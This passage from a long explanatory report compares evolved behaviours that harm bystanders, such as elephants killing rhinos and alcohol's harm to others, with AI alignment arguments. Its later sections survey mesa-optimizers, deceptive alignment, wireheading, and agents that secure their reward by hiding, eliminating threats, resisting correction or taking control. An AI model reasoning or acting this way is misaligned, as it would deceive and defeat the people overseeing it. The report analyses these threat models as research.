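In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble studied why the warblers work so hard for one chick. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as large as a young cuckoo, into a warbler nest, and the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo's begging beside the nest, the warblers brought the substitute as much food as they bring a cuckoo. A single cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of warblers.

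By that time the warblers' own chicks are already dead, so the feeding does not harm them. In other species, the host's chicks grow up alongside the cuckoo and are harmed when their parents feed it. The great spotted cuckoo lays in magpie nests, and its chick usually leaves the magpie chicks in the nest. Manuel Soler and colleagues reported in 1995 that magpies fed the cuckoo chicks preferentially, and many of the magpie chicks raised with them starve.

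Natural selection acts strongly against this kind of mistake, because a parent that loses its brood has fewer descendants. That is probably why some hosts, like the garden warblers in the earlier egg experiments, throw out eggs that look wrong. A mistake that kills another species' young may not reduce the number of descendants the parent leaves, in which case selection does not act against it.

### Elephants without elders

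Young elephants in South Africa provide the clearest case of large animals killing bystanders. Managers of Kruger National Park used to cull family groups and move the surviving calves to other reserves. Some of these orphans went to Pilanesberg National Park, which had no adult bulls. Slotow and van Dyk (2001), in *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality*, estimated that elephants there later killed up to 49 white rhinoceroses, of both sexes and all ages.

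The killers were young male elephants in musth, a state of heightened aggression that accompanies competition for mates. Males normally first enter musth at about 28, but these did so from about 18, and their first musth lasted a full term instead of a short one. In an ordinary population, the presence of older bulls suppresses musth in younger ones. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian suggests that rhinos were the usual victims because a rhino tends to stand its ground, while most animals get out of the way of an angry elephant.

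In early 1998 the park brought in six older bulls from Kruger. The young males' musth subsided and the killing stopped, as Slotow and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2000. Park staff had previously shot males that they found near dead rhinos, but that stopped the killing only until the next male matured and came into musth.

A second park then tried the same remedy. Slotow, Balfour and Howison (2001), in *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park*, counted 63 rhinos that elephants had killed there since 1991, including 21 in the second half of 1999. Five of the 63 were black rhinos, a critically endangered species. The park introduced ten older bulls in May 2000. Elephants killed no rhinos from September 2000 to May 2001, two in June 2001, and no more before the count ended that October.

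Neither park had a comparison group, and the killings in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi had always come in clusters, so a quiet year there is weak evidence by itself. The main evidence comes from Pilanesberg, where the researchers watched individual males lose musth after the older bulls arrived.

In *Reduced older male presence linked to increased rates of aggression*, Allen, Croft and Brent looked for a similar effect in a more normal population. They filmed 281 male elephants at a river in Botswana and recorded aggression towards anything other than an elephant, including vehicles, birds, zebras and bushes. When males were together, each additional bull aged 26 or over was associated with roughly 20% lower odds of such aggression in any ten-minute period. For adolescents, the odds were about 2.6 times higher when they were alone than when they were with other males. The number of older bulls was not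 associated with aggression between elephants.

These males were not in musth, and most of the aggression was mild, such as head-shaking and spreading the ears. The study therefore does not show that older bulls prevent killings by suppressing musth. Older bulls may also make younger males feel safer, or younger males may behave better near a much larger animal. In all three explanations, something outside the young male restrains him. Rangers removed that restraint when they moved the calves without adults, and no problem was apparent for about a decade.

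### Which drugs harm other people

Addiction is harder to classify because a drug can harm both the user and others. In 2010 the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and colleagues tried to measure these harms separately. At a one-day workshop, a panel of specialists, mostly from an independent committee Nutt had founded, compared 20 drugs used in Britain on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death, illness, dependence and loss of income or relationships. The other seven covered harm to others: injury, crime, family troubles, economic cost, and damage to the environment, the community and other countries.

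On each criterion, the panel gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the rest in proportion, with 0 for no harm. It then had to decide how much each criterion mattered. To do this, it asked how important the difference between 0 and 100 was on one criterion compared with the same difference on another. A drug's total harm is

$$H = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is its score on criterion $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Injury to others, for instance, had a weight of 0.115. A drug that scored 100 for injury gained 11.5 points, and one that scored 20 gained 2.3.

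| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

The criteria for harm to others had a combined weight of about 0.54, so no drug could score more than 54 for such harm. Alcohol scored 46, which means it was at or near the top on almost every criterion the panel thought important. Drinkers injure people in car crashes and fights, drinking during pregnancy can harm the child, and alcohol contributes to family breakdown and costs to hospitals, police and employers.

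The number of drinkers matters too, because the panel was judging total harm in Britain, not harm per user. Suppose one drug has 10 million users who each cause one unit of harm to others, and another has 100,000 users who each cause 20. The first drug causes five times as much harm in total. Few people in Britain used methamphetamine in 2010, and it scored only 1 for harm to others. It was much more common in Australia, where Bonomo (2019) reports a score of 24, second to alcohol's 41.

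### Disputes over the ranking

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson objected to single harm scores because they hide differences between kinds of harm that cannot be compared. They were responding to a series of such rankings, including one Nutt published in 2007. According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that his model "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", and that politicians already reduce harms to one scale when they put drugs into legal classes. The objection is weaker against separate scores for harm to users and harm to others, but each of these still adds together different kinds of harm. A broken jaw and a day's lost production both count as harm to others, and only the panel's judgement determines how many lost days equal one broken jaw.

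Dubljević (2018), in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, reviews further criticisms. The experts may have overlooked the harms of drugs they knew little about, such as khat, a stimulant leaf chewed mainly in East Africa and Yemen. They may also have based their view of alcohol mainly on heavy drinkers, who are a minority of drinkers. Dubljević therefore recommends separating the harms of use from those of abuse. The distinction would matter for deciding who is harmed, because a glass of wine with dinner is not necessarily a misfire.

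Panels in several other countries have repeated the exercise. Alcohol came first overall in the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, and a Canadian panel gave it 79 points, ahead of tobacco at 45. But *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* reports that one senior researcher took part in all five of the British, European, Australian and New Zealand rankings it compared, which probably made them more alike.

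Researchers also disagree about how much of alcohol's ranking comes from its popularity. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, which surveyed German addiction specialists, concludes that widespread use probably raised alcohol's rating for harm to others. Rose Crossin, who worked on the New Zealand ranking, denies that alcohol came first because so many people drink. The University of Otago quotes her as attributing the result to the many diseases and other disorders associated with alcohol. Her explanation accounts for harm to drinkers better than for harm to other people.

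An American panel of 17 experts (Broman, 2026) reached a different result. It scored 19 drugs and put fentanyl, a very strong opioid, first with 90 points. Methamphetamine, crack and heroin followed, and alcohol came fifth with 73. Alcohol stayed fifth even when the analysts counted only harm to others. The panel judged every drug except cannabis more harmful to users than to others, whereas the British panel had found the opposite for alcohol.

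Part of this difference reflects conditions in the United States, where fentanyl has killed very many people. But the American panel also added two criteria, withdrawal and legal consequences, that both count as harm to the user. The balance between harm to users and harm to others therefore depends partly on which criteria a panel chooses, and Broman acknowledges that no data can determine how to weight them.

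Surveys avoid the need for weights by asking people what has happened to them. A 2024 US study found that about a third of adults had ever been harmed by someone else's drinking, and about one in seven by someone else's drug use. NORML's *Aggregate Harms Associated With Use of Alcohol, Tobacco Far Outweigh Cannabis-Related Risks* (2026) cites this study to argue for cannabis reform, but the study's finding does not depend on that argument. The finding supports the British panel's judgement of how widespread alcohol's harm to others is, but not of how serious it is. People who use drugs may rank the harms differently. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, German users rated heroin, cocaine and amphetamines as more harmful overall than alcohol.

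### Smoke, gambling and overhunting

Deaths are easier to compare than scores. WHO estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke. It attributed 2.6 million deaths to alcohol in 2019. About 156,000 of these, or 6 per cent, were people killed on the roads by someone else who was drunk. That share would be higher if it included everyone killed in drunken assaults, but by this measure both drugs mainly kill their users. Alcohol's high score for harm to others comes largely from injuries, family troubles, crime and costs, which a count of deaths leaves out.

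Gambling kills few bystanders, but it harms gamblers' families. In 2017 Belinda Goodwin and colleagues in Australia asked people how many others a gambler's problems had affected. For a serious gambling problem, the typical answer was six. Those affected were mostly partners, children, other relatives and friends, and the harm ranged from arguments to the loss of a home. The figure counts the people affected but doesn't measure how badly each was harmed, so the gambler may still lose more than the other six combined.

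Overhunting harms other species on a far larger scale. Chris Darimont and colleagues (2015) compared more than 2,100 estimates of how fast people and other predators kill their prey. People took adult fish at 14 times the rate of other marine predators and killed large land carnivores at an unusually high rate. People prefer large adults, while other predators mostly take the young, and those adults would otherwise go on breeding.

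Whether overfishing is a misfire is debatable. A taste for large prey served hunters well when catching it was slow and dangerous, and modern equipment has removed that limit, much as darkness did for Kruuk's hyenas. But fishing companies also calculate their profits, and a fleet may overfish because competitors will take any fish it leaves. The evolved appetite helps explain why people buy the fish, but it explains much less about how many are caught.

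### Five routes from a misfire to an outsider

These cases reach outsiders in different ways, and one case can involve several of them.

| Route | How outsiders come to harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in service of the craving | The agent uses its general abilities to get what it craves, at others' expense | Theft to pay for heroin or gambling |
| Side effects | The behaviour releases or controls something dangerous | Second-hand smoke, drunk driving |
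| Neglect of dependents | The agent gives a false cue the care that its dependents need | Magpies that feed a cuckoo |
| A drive aimed at others | The evolved behaviour is itself an attack | Surplus killing, musth |
| Loss of a natural check | Something outside the agent used to limit the behaviour, and is gone | Absent older bulls, weapons that act at a distance, overfishing |

Planning is the route that depends most on intelligence. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could act on their craving only by pressing a lever, while a person can break into a house, forge a signature or deceive a relative. The British Home Office has estimated that regular users of heroin and crack commit about 45 per cent of thefts, burglaries and similar crimes in England and Wales. The price of illegal drugs explains some of this, since cigarettes are also addictive but few smokers burgle houses to buy them. Users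 who steal to buy drugs crave only the drug, and they harm their victims as a means of getting it.

Misfiring behaviour can harm others as a side effect, without planning or hostility. A smoker in a small flat does not want anyone else to breathe the smoke, and the harm would largely disappear if the smoker went outside. Neglect is just as indirect, but a dependent cannot walk away. In 2009 a three-month-old girl in Suwon, South Korea, starved while her parents spent long sessions at an internet café, raising a virtual child in an online game. A single case does not show how common such neglect is, but this one closely resembles the magpie's mistake.

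When an animal attacks, the victim suffers because the behaviour is working as it evolved to. Young bulls in musth threaten rivals in every elephant population. At Pilanesberg, the young bulls came into musth too early, there was no older bull to suppress it, and the rhinos would not give way. The loss of a check therefore often makes another route to misfiring dangerous. Lorenz thought of weapons in the same way. The loss is easy to overlook in advance, because nobody could have seen that anything was missing by examining a ten-year-old elephant.

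### Are misfires mostly self-harming?

In the best-known examples, the animal or person whose behaviour misfires is the one harmed, but the way researchers choose examples makes this almost inevitable. The term "evolutionary trap" covers only choices that lower the animal's own fitness, so it excludes an elephant that kills a rhino without being hurt, and a fox that later eats the hens it killed. Research on mismatch in people has concentrated on diseases such as obesity and diabetes, which harm the patients themselves. Researchers in other fields study violence, neglect and overfishing, and they seldom describe them as misfires. A survey of the literature on traps would therefore find mostly animals harming themselves, even if misfires that hurt others were common.

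The answer also depends on whether offspring count as part of the parent. Biologists record a lost brood as a loss of the parent's fitness. But the ducks that nested among gulls in Alberta generally survived, while their ducklings died. The same is true of the indigo buntings that lost nests at the forest edge and the mayflies that laid eggs on roads. If each young animal counts as a separate individual, many classic traps harm others more than the animal that made the mistake.

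Who is harmed depends most on how powerful the animal, person or AI system is. A robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers can do little damage, but an elephant with a misdirected drive can kill a two-tonne rhinoceros. A drunk person is more dangerous to others when driving than when walking. Similarly, the AI agents that have harmed third parties were able to do so because they could act on other people's systems.

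Misfires that hurt the agent also tend to limit themselves. A quoll that feels sick after eating a toad avoids the next one, an animal that dies can't repeat its mistake, and selection slowly removes the traits that led to it. None of this happens when only others are harmed. The young bull elephants at Pilanesberg lost nothing by killing rhinos until people began to shoot the elephants. The Idaho wolves likewise suffered for the sheep deaths only because federal agents intervened.

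In animals and people, misfires of appetite mostly harm the individual with the appetite, at least when harm is measured in deaths, though alcohol is a large exception on other measures. Misfires of aggression mostly harm others, and almost any misfire can harm others if the agent has enough power and nothing restrains it. Punishing the agent may not solve the problem. At Pilanesberg, shooting the elephants that had killed worked only until the next young male came into musth, whereas bringing back older bulls changed the conditions that had made the young males dangerous.

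## How the comparison entered the debate about AI, from 2007

Much of the later debate about AI draws on two essays that Yudkowsky published in 2007, although both are mainly about people.

### Yudkowsky's essays on temptation and taste

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a chocolate bar a superstimulus (a supernormal stimulus) because it has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the ancestral environment. The claim holds better for the combination than for sugar alone, since honey is about four-fifths sugar. Yudkowsky was already using terms from machine learning, and wrote that the taste of the bar "wasn't in the training dataset".

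Most of the essay is about markets. Tinbergen had no reason to keep enlarging his eggs once the birds preferred them. But a company that makes its game slightly more addictive than a rival's can take the rival's customers, and it may gain from this even if some players lose their jobs. At least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky thought that resisting such products always uses up some of a limited supply of mental energy. Many psychologists believed at the time that self-control worked this way, but when 23 laboratories repeated a standard test of the idea in 2016, they found little or no effect. One reader pointed out that a game known to be too addictive can lose customers. This reader got hooked on games easily and had never bought *World of Warcraft* for that reason.

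The second essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, had more influence on arguments about AI. It compares organisms with screwdrivers and also describes an extra step between evolution and eating chocolate. A taste bud is a sensor connected to a learning system, which makes a person want more of whatever they have just enjoyed. Evolution built the sensor and the learning system, and the person's own experience then created the desire for chocolate.

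Writers on AI later disagreed about which of these two stages training resembles. Those who compared training with evolution concluded that a network might end up with a goal its designers never chose. The AI researcher Alex Turner linked to the essay in 2022 while arguing that a system trained with rewards will not necessarily pursue reward. Both conclusions follow from the same distinction between what shapes a system and what it pursues.

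### A goal that training did not choose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed the comparison with evolution into a general argument. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimizer, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

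Hubinger and colleagues describe most organisms, such as plants, as simply carrying out heuristics that evolution has selected. Humans also plan, and for goals other than fitness, so they can do something entirely new, such as build a computer or decide to have no children. Training might likewise produce a network that plans for a goal of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits below the training process that produced it.

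They did not expect the analogy with evolution to survive close scrutiny, and offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. Their main argument for why training would produce a planner is a simple model. Suppose training can apply a total amount of selection $P$, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself uses up $f(x)$ of this total. Training spreads the rest over $N$ kinds of situation, preparing a separate response for each. The best amount of search is then

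$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right).$$

Each prepared response gets only part of the training, but the network can use its full search ability in every situation. For example, suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$.

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | Best amount of search ($x^*$) | Preparation for each situation | Total for each situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
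| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten kinds of situation, nearly all the useful work happens in training, and the result is mostly heuristics. With 200, it is better to put everything into a network that can plan. The model exaggerates the case for planning because it assumes that no response is useful in more than one kind of situation. A hatchling's rule of crawling towards the brighter horizon, however, worked on nearly every dark beach.

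A planner could still have exactly the goal that training rewards, but Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect a substitute goal. One is that a substitute can require much less thought. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain only has to watch where it is going. Another is that training may not distinguish between the two goals. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a network whose goal is to press the button behaves the same as one whose goal is to produce light.

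The difference appears when a new option becomes available. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it finds that it can suck the soil out of a potted plant. A robot that only followed a rule to run over dusty floors would leave the plant alone, so in this case the ability to plan makes the misfire worse for the owner.

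The argument rests on the assumption that a system which searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought this reasonable but in need of more study, and proponents of shard theory later disputed it. Hubinger and colleagues also noted a difference from evolution. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, while a trained system might learn what its training rewards. It could then adopt that goal, or behave well in training only to protect a different goal, a possibility they call deceptive alignment.

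### Machines that seize their own reward

A system that does aim for reward can misfire in another way, which AI researchers call wireheading, a word they also use for what Olds and Milner's rats did. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes it as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. For example, a program that plays a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. Researchers disagree about what such a machine would do next. It might stop acting once it had the maximum score, which would make it useless but otherwise harmless, or it might treat the people who wanted it to work as a threat to its reward.

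Ring and Orseau analysed both possibilities in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an ideal agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, that learns about its environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They gave it a "delusion box", a device that can replace anything the agent perceives, including its reward.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings at least $p$, since the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it brings at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

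$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If ordinary work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will switch to the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box works. After that, nothing outside can increase its reward. Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, but unlike a drug user, the agent can still reason and perceive the world perfectly well. This is the clearest example of the inert machine, and it assumes that nothing can hurt the agent or switch it off.

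Ring and Orseau then dropped that assumption and let the environment change the agent's program. In the case they worked out, a changed agent would get no further reward, so its best strategy was the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They do not discuss harm to people, but they mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways a similar agent might stay safe.

A machine that already gives itself the maximum reward every day can increase its total only by surviving longer. Suppose the maximum is 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody switches the machine off for good. It can expect a total of about 100, or about 1,000 if it reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent. But if each day's reward counts only half as much as the previous day's, the same precaution raises the total from 1.98 to 2.00, which would hardly justify any effort. A machine that discounts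 future rewards this steeply is therefore much closer to the inert one.

People may also control the reward directly, by pressing a button or rating the machine's answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that a wireheading agent would then have a reason to coerce or harm them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would behave well until it had a workable plan to take control, because people would notice and stop it if it tampered too early.

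Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may aim for its reward signal rather than what the signal stands for, because its experience can never show which of the two its designers meant. Suppose a screen shows a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can hold a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that its reward depends on the number the camera sees. No later observation will contradict this, because all its rewards come through the camera.

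Cohen and colleagues need several more assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses, must plan rationally, and must not start with a strong bias towards the meaning its designers intended. Its possible actions must be varied enough for it to take over the reward, and it must be able to outwit people who try to stop it. Under these conditions, it would keep using resources to make its reward a little more secure. According to the University of Oxford's account of the work, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none to grow food.

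Some designs aim to remove the motive for tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent should judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a robot rewarded for assembling parts considers rewriting its program to reward idleness. Its current reward function gives an idle future very little value, so the robot leaves the program alone. The same reasoning could make it resist designers who want to correct a mistaken reward function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that agents value the state of the world as they model it rather than their own inputs. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard observes that a bad model causes trouble long before wireheading does. For instance, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die.

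The predictions differ mainly in what they assume about the agent's aims and surroundings.

| Prediction | What the agent aims for | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes inert | A high reward signal | Nothing threatens the signal, or the agent cares very little about the future |
| It secures its reward against people | A high reward signal for as long as possible | People can interrupt the signal, and the agent can plan far ahead and defeat them |
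| It leaves the signal alone | Things in the world that training taught it to value | Training did not reward it for tampering |

Rats and drug users seem to fit the first two rows better than the third. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats were nearly inert, but they had no way to protect their supply. People who steal to pay for heroin do act against others to secure a reward, although most don't plan decades ahead. Turner and his colleagues defend the third prediction by pointing out that most people have never taken heroin and don't want to, even though they know it would feel very good.

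### Shard theory

In the online essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) compare the training of AI with learning in a human lifetime. Their reasons for rejecting evolution as the model became the subject of a separate dispute. They describe a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, and call each such influence a shard.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives friendship as an example. When someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell the joke. After many such occasions, thinking of the friend makes the person want to see them. The person has come to value the friend rather than the reward that strengthened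 those thoughts.

On this view, a person considering heroin judges the idea by what they already value, such as their family and work, and these count against it. A trained agent that understood how to tamper with its reward might reject the idea in the same way. However, if an agent tampered by accident during training, the high reward would strengthen whatever had led it to do so. In Redish's model of addiction, too, the trouble begins only once the user has tried the drug.

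An agent made of shards is a heuristic bundle, but its parts can be more sophisticated than a gull's rule for retrieving eggs. The Alignment Forum's summary of shard theory suggests that some shards in large networks may be intelligent enough to negotiate with each other. This might explain why people act against their own better judgement, or change their values after reflecting on them.

Critics doubt that human learning depends so heavily on context. In *Shard Theory* (2024), a review of the psychology, ErisApprentice finds that the emphasis on context fits conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a child who hears that lying is wrong may apply this to situations where nobody has ever rewarded or punished them for lying. The more people learn this way, the less their values depend on context.

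### Why a bundle might be safer

The main argument that such agents would be safer is that they would not push any single goal to an extreme. A gull will retrieve a giant egg if an experimenter puts one beside the nest, but it does not search the island for bigger eggs or try to make one. An optimizer that valued eggs by their size would do both, and so would seek out the cases where size is a poor guide to an egg's value.

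The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, made a related case against wrapper-minds, agents that have a fixed goal wrapped around all their other abilities. This report calls such agents coherent optimizers. People can come to love things they once knew nothing about, and can change their minds about what is right. An AI system that could do the same might be open to persuasion. A reader, Donald Hobson, objected that hardly any possible systems with changeable goals would be persuadable in the way people are. For example, a machine might maximize paper clips until it saw a walrus wearing a hat, and then switch to staples.

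Another reader thought a bundle would tolerate mistakes better. A small error in a single fixed goal could leave out something essential, and a powerful optimizer would sacrifice it completely. If many human-like agents had to bargain with each other, a small error in their design might still lead to a result people would find acceptable.

These arguments concern the most extreme outcomes and do not show that a bundle is harmless. The young elephants at Pilanesberg had no single overriding goal, and they still killed rhinos. A bundle also protects people only if it includes concern for people and that concern is active when it matters. Turner himself mentions that a parent who claims to love a child unconditionally loves the child only in certain circumstances, such as when the child still resembles the person they came to love.

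### Could the parts produce a single goal?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts shards as a stage in an agent's development, but argues that training eventually pushes agents towards a fixed goal. The first reason is that any fixed set of heuristics will, in some environment, fail to serve $R$, the standard by which training strengthens some behaviour and weakens the rest. If the environments are varied enough, only an agent that pursues $R$ explicitly will do well in all of them. The second reason is that in some environments the agent has barely enough resources to succeed, so any effort it spends on another goal lowers its score. Training will therefore gradually remove the other goals.

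In a long reply, a critic disputed both the structure and the goal. The critic argued that an agent that understands $R$ but wants something else entirely can score just as well during training, so high scores do not show that it values $R$. Showing an agent more situations may only improve its knowledge of what training rewards. It could even learn the exact code of $R$ and remain indifferent to it. The critic also thought the argument was circular, because its defenders could answer any counterexample by saying that the training had not been varied enough.

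In another version of the argument, the defender said that an agent with limited memory cannot store a rule for every situation, so in a sufficiently varied world it needs a way to invent new ones. Training would build this mechanism only if its rules served $R$, and would give it authority over the older rules so that it could correct them. The critic agreed that capable agents need such a mechanism, but saw no reason for it to have that authority. Existing shards could use it in unfamiliar situations, keep the new rule, and otherwise work as before.

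The critic and the defender both used humans as evidence. Human planning does not serve genetic fitness, and the critic doubted that evolution could easily have produced a mutation that made it do so. By the time an agent can plan in general, it may also be changing too fast for the process that shaped it to keep up. The defender replied that people spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, fully exposed to natural selection. But that long exposure did not make them value fitness, which seems to support the critic more. The defender allowed that development can stop halfway, as it did with humans, and eventually left open whether the mechanism would be a fixed wrapper. By then they mainly disagreed about how long training would keep control of the agent, and neither had evidence from trained networks to settle it.

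An agent might also unify itself by thinking about its own behaviour. Someone who notices that they always flee from spiders may decide that they want to avoid spiders and start choosing holidays accordingly, which turns a reaction into a goal. Conflicts between rules give an agent another reason to make its behaviour consistent. If it pays a pound to swap tea for coffee in the morning and another pound to swap back in the evening, anyone who controls the clock can drain its account. A reflective agent could prevent this by settling on a fixed ranking of tea and coffee, but it could also just stop making the trades.

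Negotiation between the parts could lead to the same result. If the shards agree on how much weight each of them gets and stick to it, the agent as a whole maximizes

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n,$$

where $U_i$ is what one shard values and $w_i$ is its weight. That is a coherent optimizer, though not necessarily one with a narrow goal. Pope makes a similar point about people, whose ideal policy would be a compromise between all their different values. What happens to the weaker values depends on how quickly the stronger ones are satisfied. Suppose one shard has a weight of 0.9 and another, which cares about people, has 0.1. If each gains less and less from additional resources (in proportion to their logarithm, say), the best plan gives the second shard 10 per cent of everything. If every additional unit is worth as much as the last, the best plan gives it nothing.

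The pieces could also stay separate but build a machine with a single goal. In a reply to nostalgebraist, Vladimir Nesov agreed that human values do not work like a fixed goal, but expected that people or human-like AI systems would eventually want such a machine to manage resources on a very large scale, because it would waste less. Turner questioned whether consistent decisions require a single goal, and added that nobody had found a unified goal, active in every context, inside a trained network. Nesov's argument does not depend on such a goal arising in training.

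## The dispute over whether evolution is a fair comparison, from 2022

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made human evolution a major part of their case that advanced AI will probably be disastrous. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a published dialogue, quotes Soares's version of the argument. In it, apes cannot reason about fitness, so they eat and mate because it feels good. Their human descendants can reason about fitness, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

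Soares expected AI systems to go through a similar change, which he called a sharp left turn. A system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new situations, but its alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) would not.

### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains the argument's starting point by comparing an AI to a plant, which a gardener can grow without knowing much about DNA. The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows.

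1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food.
2. It gave people tastes for sugar, fat and salt, rather than a desire for energy or descendants.
3. Once people could invent new foods, they followed these tastes. They made ice cream, and later sucralose, a sweetener that provides practically no energy.
4. Training also selects by results, so the link between what developers reward and what an AI ends up wanting is complicated and hard to predict.
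5. A far more capable AI would have far more options, and those it liked best would probably have little to do with what its developers wanted.
6. Developers cannot find and fix every such gap in advance, because some appear only after the AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.
7. Most of the things such an AI might want would be easier to get without people, so it would kill them.

Ice cream and sucralose support different steps of the argument. Ice cream is hard to predict, but it would have been good for a hungry ancestor, while sucralose provides sweetness without the calories that sweetness once signalled. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the book's warning that an AI might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". For example, a system that valued grateful replies might prefer to generate them itself.

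Neither food example supports the last premise. A person who drinks diet cola harms nobody else, so the danger to other people has to come from the AI's power and what it would do with the resources people need.

### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

The book imagines aliens who know which nutrients humans evolved to seek and predict that humans will love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. In *And it was surprisingly good*, a blogger describes serving this to other writers. About ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one was undecided. They were all volunteers and compared the bear fat with ice cream from memory.

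Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets do not sell bear fat as a treat. Other readers pointed out that bears are much harder to farm than cows. One argued that the aliens could have worked out most of the answer, because people were bound to mass-produce food from tame plant-eaters and sugar from plants. This reader added that cream is easier to digest in large amounts than pure fat, because its fat is dispersed in water. Another objected that such reasoning is much easier in hindsight, and asked the one who made the argument for a similar prediction about something they did not already know.

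The aliens correctly predicted the kind of food but not the product. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, the optimist Simplicia thinks aliens could have foreseen that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than the frequency of their genes. The pessimist Doomimir agrees, but thinks the same aliens would predict that today's chatbots care about things humans have no words for. Knowing the general kind of goal may be enough if an AI's values only have to be roughly right, and much of the dispute is about whether roughly right values are good enough.

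### Ice cream and the reward system

Quintin Pope, a proponent of shard theory, denied that liking ice cream is an example of misgeneralization. Eating ice cream triggers a child's reward system, and the child learns to want more, which is how such learning normally works. The coin agent, by contrast, learned in one set of levels and then failed in another. Ancient and modern people are separate learners with much the same reward system and different experiences, not one person trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. One critic suggested that misgeneralization at this level would look like a child who learns to enjoy licking cold things and then licks a metal pole in winter.

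This matters in practice because developers can change what they reward, whereas natural selection could not withdraw the reward when ice cream appeared. A reader of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* commented that his advice not to reward AIs for bad actions assumes the developers want a well-behaved system.

Pope's critics replied that the argument concerns an earlier step, when natural selection built the child's reward system around sweetness, which no longer reliably indicates nutrition. The child learns correctly from that system. One critic agreed that ice cream is therefore a case of rewarding the wrong thing, but expected developers to make the same mistake by choosing a simple reward over a correct one. In that case, ice cream is a better warning about reward hacking than about goal misgeneralization.

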